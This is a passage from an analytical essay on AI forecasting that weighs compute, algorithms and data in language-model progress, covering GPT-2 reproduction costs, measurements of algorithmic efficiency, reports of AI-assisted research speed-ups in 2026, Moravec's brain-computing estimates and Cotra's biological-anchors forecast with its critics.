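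The missing input was the method, since researchers did not invent the transformer until 2017. Before then, the best neural language models were LSTMs, networks dating from 1997 that read a text one token at a time and carry forward a running summary. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that at 2017 training budgets, an LSTM needed about 77 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach the same loss. At that ratio, matching a four-month transformer run on Blue Gene/L would have taken an LSTM 27 years, and matching a ten-day run on Tianhe-1A would have taken two years. LSTMs also have to process tokens in order, so they make poor use of a machine with thousands of processors.

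Reproducing GPT-2 is now cheap. Andrej Karpathy estimated that the original training run cost about $43,000. In July 2024 he reproduced the model in 24 hours on eight rented GPUs for $672. By early 2026 he could match its average score on a set of standard tests in about three hours for about $73.

If the GPUs ran at half their peak speed, they performed about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in those three hours, a thirtieth of the estimate for GPT-2. With Karpathy's methods, Blue Gene/L could have trained a comparable model in less than a week, and even ASCI White could have done it in about four months. But researchers found those methods through thousands of experiments, each of which would have occupied the world's fastest computer for days in 2005.

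### Dividing the credit

Several teams have tried to measure how much of the progress since 2012 came from compute and how much from algorithms. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fits a version of Hoffmann's formula to the results of 231 models on standard collections of text. In this version, each year of better algorithms has the same effect as multiplying the number of weights and the amount of training text by some factor.

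By their estimate, the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms were worth 22,000 times as much compute. Actual compute grew about a million-fold. Ho and colleagues also divided the improvement between particular pairs of models, giving each factor its average contribution over all the orders in which one could add them:

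| Older model | Newer model | More weights and text | Better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2012 | LSTM, 2016 | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network, 2012 | GPT-2, 2019 | 75% | 25% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |

The third column includes the contribution of more training text as well as hardware. More than a third of the improvement from the 2018 transformer to GPT-3 came from training on more text, which requires both the text and the compute to process it. Some of the improvement that the table attributes to algorithms may also have come from better text, because the method can't distinguish the two.

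Ho's team was also uneasy about the figure of 22,000, since no pair of models in its data showed a gain that large. The figure was extrapolated from a yearly rate, on the assumption that an improvement yields a gain of the same factor at every scale.

Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption by replacing the newer parts of a small modern transformer with older ones and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most changes increased the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the change back to an LSTM, accounted for a factor of 7.9. Even after adding generous estimates for improvements they had not tested, such as better datasets, they could account for a factor of only about 76.

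They then trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size and found that the transformer's advantage grew from 8-fold at one level of loss to 29-fold at a lower one. Extrapolated to 2023 budgets, the advantage of early transformers over LSTMs was a factor of 352. Hoffmann's correction, which hardly matters for small models, added a factor of 3.7, and everything else added 2.6. The product of these factors is about 3,400, much closer to 22,000.

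If this is right, nobody can cleanly separate the gains due to added compute from those due to a better architecture. Suppose a laboratory starts with a small LSTM and ends with a transformer trained on a million times as much compute. Switching from the LSTM to the transformer is equivalent to multiplying the LSTM's compute by 8 at the small budget and by 352 at the large one. The total gain is equivalent to a 352-million-fold increase in LSTM compute.

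If the laboratory changes the algorithm first, the change contributes a factor of 8, or about 10% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If it adds the compute first, the same change contributes a factor of 352, or about 30%. The final model is the same either way. The difference can't be attributed to either input alone, which was also true when Fichte and colleagues ran old and new puzzle solvers on old and new computers.

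A serious weakness of the experiments is that the largest transformer had only 29 million weights. The factor of 352 depends on extending two fitted lines across several orders of magnitude, and a small error in either slope would change it a lot. LSTMs might also scale better with more careful tuning, which few researchers have tried. But the qualitative finding fits other evidence, such as Karpathy's miniature vision transformer, which performed badly with the compute of 1989.

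A shortage of compute can also hide good algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method might look mediocre, or even harmful, in every experiment a small laboratory can afford. Slower hardware growth would then delay both larger models and the discovery of better methods.

### Compute and research in late 2026

AI companies are still adding compute quickly, but growth has slowed. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. The compute used to train notable models had been growing about fourfold a year. That pace cannot last long if chip sales grow only 2.5-fold a year, unless training takes an ever larger share of the chips.

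Training already competes for hardware with running the models. Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents more than quadrupled in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips are better at running them.

Google has followed the approach the scaling laws suggest. The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building much larger* quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying the next generation of Gemini would need "much larger base models". Google was then training Gemini 4, its most ambitious training run to date. One of the resulting models, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend on Google DeepMind's internal index of capability. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that Google attributed this to more compute and organisational investment,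 and saw no significant speed-up from AI doing the research.

By contrast, a month later DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The October statement deserves more weight because it rested on a measured trend, although the situation may have changed since then.

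Better evidence comes from Anthropic, where the evaluation organisation METR spent eleven weeks with access to internal data. METR published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on well-specified tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

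*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration, and attributed perhaps 80% of it to AI assistance. The size of the effect is less certain than the interval suggests. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

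Up to October 2026, METR saw no slowdown in progress at Anthropic, and according to Lorica it found no obvious bottleneck for the year ahead. This fits poorly with the purely compute-based forecast in the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, which argued that the fast progress of recent models would slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been rapidly increasing the share of compute they spent on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. A share that rises from 1% to 50% grows 50-fold, but after that it can at most double. The argument is sensible, and progress may still slow in 2027.

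But AI assistance also requires hardware, because every AI agent that writes code or runs an experiment uses inference compute. A company that moves chips from training models to running AI agents that do research will appear to make faster algorithmic progress, although it used compute to get that progress.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the leading closed ones. In early December, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, first among them. Most open-weight developers probably have much less compute than the leading American companies. The short gap therefore suggests that good methods spread quickly and keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. It doesn't show that these developers could have reached that capability first.

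### Are text and experiments running short?

Hoffmann's formula implies that the text a model needs grows with the square root of its training compute. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post about Anthropic's Claude Mythos, speculates that its training took around 10²⁷ FLOP. At 20 tokens per weight, a model trained with that much compute would have 2.9 trillion weights and need 58 trillion tokens.

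In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that people had written roughly 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. A model that needed all of it would take about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP to train, or 27 times the compute guessed for Mythos. If training compute grows fourfold a year, developers would use all of the text in two to three years, or sooner if they train smaller models on more text.

Developers can partly get around the limited supply of text by reusing good text several times, generating more with existing models, or selecting better text. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of training collections in which most older ones were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, while a newer, carefully filtered one reportedly gave a tenfold gain. Reinforcement learning needs tasks with checkable answers rather than more web pages. So the supply of text probably limits overall progress less than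 it limits the original approach of training larger models on more web pages.

Compute for experiments is harder to judge. If the best algorithms show their value only at large scale, researchers need large experiments to find them, and faster AI programmers can't remove that need. But access to experiments is clearly not sufficient. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time and achieved at most 15% of the human method's improvement. They seem to have lacked ideas more than compute. That result is compatible with METR's, since an assistant can speed up a human team a great deal even if it can't replace the team.

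Algorithms were the main limit on a model like GPT-2 until 2017. Hardware for a single training run existed 9 to 14 years before OpenAI announced the model, but hardware for the necessary experiments did not. Since about 2018, hardware has been the main limit on better language models. More compute has reliably reduced their error, though much of its value has depended on algorithms that work best at large scale. Data was not scarce before 2022, and developers were using too little of the text they had. Data is now a partial limit. Validation did not limit the building of these models, because researchers could immediately measure the loss on unseen text. There is no lag to report, because nobody had predicted how much hardware a model like GPT-2 would need.

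## Forecasts based on the computing power of the brain

Forecasters have made hardware forecasts for human-level intelligence, though not for GPT-2, since the 1970s. They treat the brain as a computer, estimate its speed, and predict when a machine will match it. Hans Moravec made the best-known early estimate in the 1998 article that also contains the ladder of vision tasks.

### From the retina to the whole brain

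Moravec began with the retina because biologists understood it well and programmers had written software that does a similar job. About a million nerve fibres carry the retina's output to the brain. Each one signals differences in brightness, over space or time, in one small patch of the image. The retina therefore detects edges and motion at a million points, about ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

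1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

Moravec estimated that the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. It would also take 100 million megabytes of memory if each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons) stores one byte.

The figure of 100 instructions is fairly plausible. The first layer of AlexNet also detects edges, and it uses 726 operations for each filter at each position. The step from retina to brain is much weaker, because it assumes that all brain tissue does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. Moravec also gave the retina an area of less than one square centimetre, when it is about ten, and correcting this would reduce the ratio of 100,000 to a few thousand. In the same article, scaling by the number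 of neurons gives a ratio of only 1,000, which puts the brain's computing power at a million MIPS.

Moravec's own figure had already changed twice, as he recalled in 2004 in *Robot Predictions Evolution*:

| When he made the estimate | Method | Operations per second | When a computer would reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s | Counting switching operations in the brain | 10¹² | About 1984, with a project on the scale of Apollo |
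| Late 1970s | The same | 10¹² | About 2000, in a supercomputer |
| Mid-1980s | Retina, scaled by neurons | 10¹³ | 2020 to 2030, for $10,000 |
| Late 1990s | Retina, scaled by volume | 10¹⁴ | By about 2030, for $1,000 |

The first two dates differ because Moravec had stopped expecting a government to pay for an Apollo project in AI. Between the last two, the requirement rose tenfold and the budget fell tenfold, but the date hardly moved, because computers were getting cheaper faster than he had expected.

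Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue. He had put the machine's chess-playing power at 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov's brain was a thirtieth as efficient at chess as a machine built for it. This is a weak check because nobody had measured that efficiency, and Deep Blue's speed is evidence only of how much computing one search method needed. If Deep Blue had needed a tenth of the computing, an efficiency of 1/300 would have sounded just as plausible. Hippke estimates that Stockfish needs only 68 MIPS to match Kasparov, which would make Kasparov's brain less than a millionth as efficient.

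### The years at 1 MIPS

If computing power mattered so much, Moravec had to explain why AI had progressed so slowly while computers improved so quickly. He argued that AI researchers had not benefited from the improvement. Computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS.

*Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) describes AI laboratories using $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations a few years later. Each generation gave more computing per dollar, but laboratories had less to spend on each machine, which held speeds down. Once prices could hardly fall further, speeds rose to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998.

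This seems right for ordinary laboratories but not for the best-equipped projects. DARPA listed vision computers of 30 to 40 MIPS in 1983, Dickmanns's van had about 10 MIPS in 1987, and Warp was faster still.

It is harder to tell how much the stall delayed AI. One good example in support of Moravec's argument is EQP, a program that in 1996 proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks at 50 MIPS. At 1 MIPS it would have needed almost five years, and probably nobody would have let it finish. On the other hand, the software on the Autonomous Land Vehicle would have confused dirt with road no matter how fast its computer was.

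### When $1,000 bought the speed of a brain

In 1998, Moravec expected supercomputers to exceed the brain's speed within about ten years, but he thought nobody would use one to imitate a person when people were so much cheaper. He therefore based his forecast on when a $1,000 computer would be fast enough. Both of his predictions about supercomputers were right. Blue Gene/L passed 10¹⁴ operations per second, his estimate of the brain's speed, in 2005, and its owners used it for scientific simulation.

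That date depends on which operations count. In 2018 Nvidia released the RTX 2080 Ti, a graphics card with a list price of about $1,000 that could perform about 10¹⁴ operations per second on the low-precision matrix arithmetic that neural networks mostly use, but only about an eighth as many on ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. By 2025, a $2,000 card could perform 10¹⁴ 32-bit operations per second too. An ordinary desktop processor, which is closer to what Moravec meant by MIPS, still reached only about 1% of his figure. On balance, "the 2020s" was a very good forecast of the price of computing speed, made more than twenty years ahead.

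However, the 2018 card had only 11 gigabytes of memory, about one nine-thousandth of what Moravec thought a brain needed. Even GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, would have taken 350 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. In 2026, $1,000 still did not buy a computer that met his full specification.

In 2018, machines could beat champions at Go and recognise objects in photographs. Within two years they could also write coherent paragraphs and drive passengers around part of Phoenix, but they could not do most office jobs or tidy a room. By February 2026 they could do most tasks that take a person seconds and many that take hours, but the models that did so had been trained in data centres on hardware worth vastly more than $1,000.

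Moravec had partly foreseen this. He wrote that factories would train robots' software on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own, then copy the results into each robot. Such a computer, running at 10¹⁷ operations per second, would perform about 8 × 10²³ operations in three months. That is slightly more than DeepMind used to train Gopher, and about a thousandth of what Claude Mythos is guessed to have needed. He was right to separate training from use, but he probably greatly underestimated the compute that training would take.

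He also seems to have allowed time for software development. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecast by the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, reports that in 1999 he predicted human-level AI for 2040, at least ten years after he expected the hardware to be cheap.

### Houseflies, guppies and cars

If 100 million MIPS can do the work of 100 billion neurons, each neuron is equivalent to 1,000 instructions per second. Moravec used this ratio to compare robots with animals. He equated Navlab, which ran at 100 MIPS, with the 100,000 neurons of a housefly. In 2004 he compared the brainpower of self-navigating vehicles from the company Seegrid, which ran at about 1,000 MIPS, to that of a guppy.

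The same conversion works for the other vehicles, if each operation counts as one instruction:

| Vehicle | Share of Moravec's figure for a human brain | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Navlab, 1995 | 0.0001% | Steer across the United States while people worked the pedals |
| Stanley, 2005 | 0.03% | Finish a desert race without a driver |
| Boss, 2007 | 0.2% | Drive among other cars on closed streets |
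| Tesla with Hardware 3, 2019 | 144% | Drive under supervision |
| Tesla with Hardware 4, 2023 | 243% | Carry passengers without a driver in a few cities from 2026 |

The scale puts the vehicles in a sensible order, but it does not predict what any of them could do. Navlab could follow a motorway for hours but could not brake for a lorry, whereas a housefly can dodge a swatting hand. A Hardware 3 car, at the top of the scale, has more computing power than a human brain but still needs a human to supervise it.

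One explanation is that TOPS overstates what these computers can do. Moravec thought a well-balanced computer should be able to read its whole memory in about a second, which for his brain-sized machine means 10¹⁴ bytes per second. Hardware 4 reads about 4.5 × 10¹¹, less than half of one per cent of that. Driving without supervision therefore took more than a brain's worth of hardware as measured in TOPS, but far less as measured by memory bandwidth. The comparison is too imprecise for Tesla to have used it in 2016 to decide what hardware to put in its cars.

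### Cotra's forecast

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, asked how much compute it would take to train a machine with abilities like a brain's, and when a developer could afford it. She was forecasting "transformative AI", meaning AI with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, put the brain at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, ten times Moravec's figure. Published estimates ranged from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much as the brain, because human designs still seemed less efficient than natural ones, and that it would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ weights, in line with the neural networks of 2020. Then

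training compute = F × H × D,

where F is the compute per second of experience, H is the length in seconds of one training example, and D is the number of examples, which grows with the number of weights.

H, the "horizon", is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change improved the model. It is about a second for predicting the next word and might be years for learning to run a company. Suppose the model needs one example per weight and each example lasts nine hours, or about 32,000 seconds. Training then takes 10¹⁶ × 32,000 × (3 × 10¹⁴), or about 10³⁵ FLOP.

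Cotra was unsure of the horizon, and also of whether this was the right way to use the brain at all, so the forecast combines six estimates, or "anchors". The medians here come from a summary by Epoch AI, and the probabilities from Cotra:

| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computing by one brain from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of seconds to minutes | 10³² | 20% |
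| Genome | Brain-sized compute, but only as many weights as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of hours to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of weeks to years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | All computing by animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. That anchor is based mostly on nematodes, which are tiny worms. Cotra assumed that 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time over 10¹⁶ seconds, each performing 10,000 FLOP per second, about as many as a nematode.

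Cotra also ruled out any requirement below about 10²³ FLOP, the compute used to train DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaStar. She reasoned that if so little compute were enough, some company would already have spent the money and succeeded.

To turn the requirement into a date, Cotra assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. Cotra also assumed that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. These assumptions gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and a 78% chance by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050.

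### Which inputs were wrong

By 2026 most forecasters expected human-level AI much sooner than 2050. That February, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander examined where Cotra's forecast had gone wrong. He relied on John Crox's 2025 comparison of its assumptions with Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra had come close on spending and the price of compute, but had left out the growing length of training runs. Her largest error was in the rate of algorithmic improvement, which was about 200% a year rather than the 30% she had assumed.

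Alexander writes that Cotra expected AI to improve 3.6-fold a year, counting compute and algorithms together, and that the true figure was 10.7. The first number is doubtful. Cotra's long-run assumptions multiply to about 2.4, and 3.6 is also Alexander's figure for the measured growth in compute alone. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and the medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10³⁴:

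| Yearly growth in compute and algorithms combined | Years to close the gap | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4-fold (Cotra's long-run assumptions) | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6-fold (Alexander's figure for Cotra) | 21 | 2041 |
| 5.6-fold (Cotra's assumptions, with only algorithms corrected) | 15 | 2035 |
| 10.7-fold (measured) | 11 | 2031 |

Growth of 2.4-fold reproduces Cotra's median, so it probably describes the forecast better. The table also supports Alexander's main conclusion that correcting the rate for algorithms alone removes most of the difference.

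Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time and then assumed slower progress, reasoning that researchers could not directly optimise for a goal as vague as transformative AI. In the report, Cotra acknowledged having studied this input the least. The blogger Nostalgebraist identified the same weakness at the time. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the model with faster progress and got a median of 2036.

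The problem is bigger than one wrong parameter. If the value of an algorithm depends on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, a forecaster can't simply multiply a yearly rate of algorithmic progress by the growth in hardware.

Alexander also concludes that progress has ruled out the short-horizon anchor, because AI can already do tasks that take people seconds and is not yet transformative. This seems to confuse two meanings of horizon. Cotra's H is the length of a training example, not of the tasks the trained model can do. Language models learned mostly by predicting the next token, which is a very short horizon, and they can now do work that takes people hours. This is evidence for the short-horizon anchor, though developers have been adding more training on long tasks.

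Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* reports a different objection, from the commenter David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra had compared artificial designs with natural ones, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, to judge how much worse than a brain an artificial design would be. The results suggested a factor of about 300. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that these comparisons have almost nothing to do with the state of AI algorithms in 2020, and would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040.

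This is a serious problem for a forecast that then counts algorithmic progress from 2020. The objection also applies to the factor of ten that Cotra settled on for the compute a model runs on. Cotra estimates that a tenfold change in that compute changes the training requirement about a hundredfold, because a bigger model also needs more examples. At 2.4-fold annual growth, a hundredfold change moves the forecast date by more than five years.

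Other critics thought Alexander too generous. An estimate built from five factors, each wrong by about a factor of two, will typically be wrong by a factor of four or five, because some of the errors cancel. This method works only if the person guessing knows something about each factor. These critics took the nematodes as a sign that Cotra lacked that knowledge, since the computing done by individual worms has no obvious bearing on how hard it is to design an intelligent machine. Alexander had already argued that the extreme anchors cancel out and that keeping only the medium one barely changes the result. The critics were not reassured, because the same reasoning had produced both the absurd anchors and the sensible one.

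The criticism of the anchors has merit, since they range from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹. At 2.4-fold annual growth, crossing that range takes 34 years, so the choice of anchor largely determines the forecast date. At 10.7-fold growth, it takes less than 13 years. Errors in estimating the requirement matter less when growth is fast, which may be the main reason the corrected forecast looks good.

It is also too early to call the corrected forecast accurate. Alexander compared it with what people expected in 2026, not with the arrival of transformative AI, which had not happened by December. Cotra's original forecast gave transformative AI only about an 8% chance of arriving before 2030, so if it does arrive by then, that forecast will have done badly.

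### Do brains and machines use computing in the same way?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of AI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers use 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. In Yudkowsky's view, they also use computing power differently, so equal amounts of it don't imply equal abilities. He expected researchers to find new methods, probably well before 2050, that would make any estimate based on the methods of 2020 irrelevant.

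The essay opens with an imaginary Moravec who predicts in 1988 that human-level AI will arrive in about 2010. This is a little unfair, because Moravec's book of that year gives 2010 as roughly when a giant machine would be as fast as a brain, and a section heading puts "human equivalence" 40 years away, in 2028.

Chess supports Yudkowsky, because a brain is such an inefficient chess player that its speed is no guide to what a chess machine needs.

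The best reply is that scaling laws give computing a measured relationship with ability, which wattage lacks. Vision is also a better case for the comparison than chess, because evolution spent hundreds of millions of years improving it, and convolutional networks detect some of the same features as the retina. But scaling laws relate compute to error, without reference to brains. They justify Cotra's use of compute as a measure of progress, but they don't show that 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP is the right target.

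Yudkowsky's prediction of a shift to new methods has a mixed record. The models of 2024 improve their answers by computing for longer before they reply, which Astral Codex Ten considers too small a change to count as the shift he predicted. Critics of that view think it does count, because it sped up progress without a matching increase in training compute. The change did speed up progress, but developers built it on the same large networks, so it looks more like an addition to the old method than a replacement. By the expectations of 2026, Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* notes that he gave few dates of his own, though he once offered even odds on 2030.

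### An earliest date or a latest one?

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, defended the forecast more narrowly, as a way to bound AI timelines, in the Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. How well it bounds them depends on which hardware the forecaster counts.

Moravec estimated the computing power needed to run a mind. If machines will be no more efficient than brains, the date when that much computing power becomes affordable is a reasonable lower bound on when human-level AI will arrive. Chess machines were far more efficient than brains, so a bound calculated this way for chess would have been badly wrong. The bound for general ability has held so far, because nobody built a human-level machine before 2018.

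Cotra estimated the computing needed to train a mind by brute force with the methods of 2020. Epoch AI describes this as a "soft upper bound" on the date such a mind will arrive, because someone might first find a method that needs less computing. It could also arrive later than that date, since brute force might not work or the data might not exist.

Neither date is a good central estimate by itself, because a central estimate also needs a forecast of how fast algorithms will improve, which Cotra got most wrong. The *AI Futures* group credits brain-based forecasts with a "surprisingly good track record", because Moravec and, around 2000, the forecasters Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg gave dates that look sensible today. That record is good only if human-level AI arrives roughly when people now expect it. The group no longer uses the brain to estimate how much computing power is required. It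 instead extrapolates from the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, which is better evidence now that such measurements exist.

If Mythos took 10²⁷ FLOP to train, and algorithms have tripled in efficiency every year since 2020, training it with 2020 methods would have taken about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is well above the lifetime anchor but less than a hundredth of the short-horizon anchor. If transformative AI arrives within the next few years, the three highest anchors will have been much too high.

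Hardware was the main limit on general intelligence for ordinary laboratories until at least the 1990s, and training compute has been a main limit since about 2018. Algorithms were a limit throughout, and their improvement was the hardest part to forecast. Data and validation play almost no part in either forecast. Cotra assumed that suitable data would exist, and neither Cotra nor Moravec allowed time for showing that a machine was safe or reliable enough to use. The lag from Moravec's $1,000 computer is eight years and growing if the 2018 graphics card counts as that computer, but it has not begun if the computer must also have the required memory.
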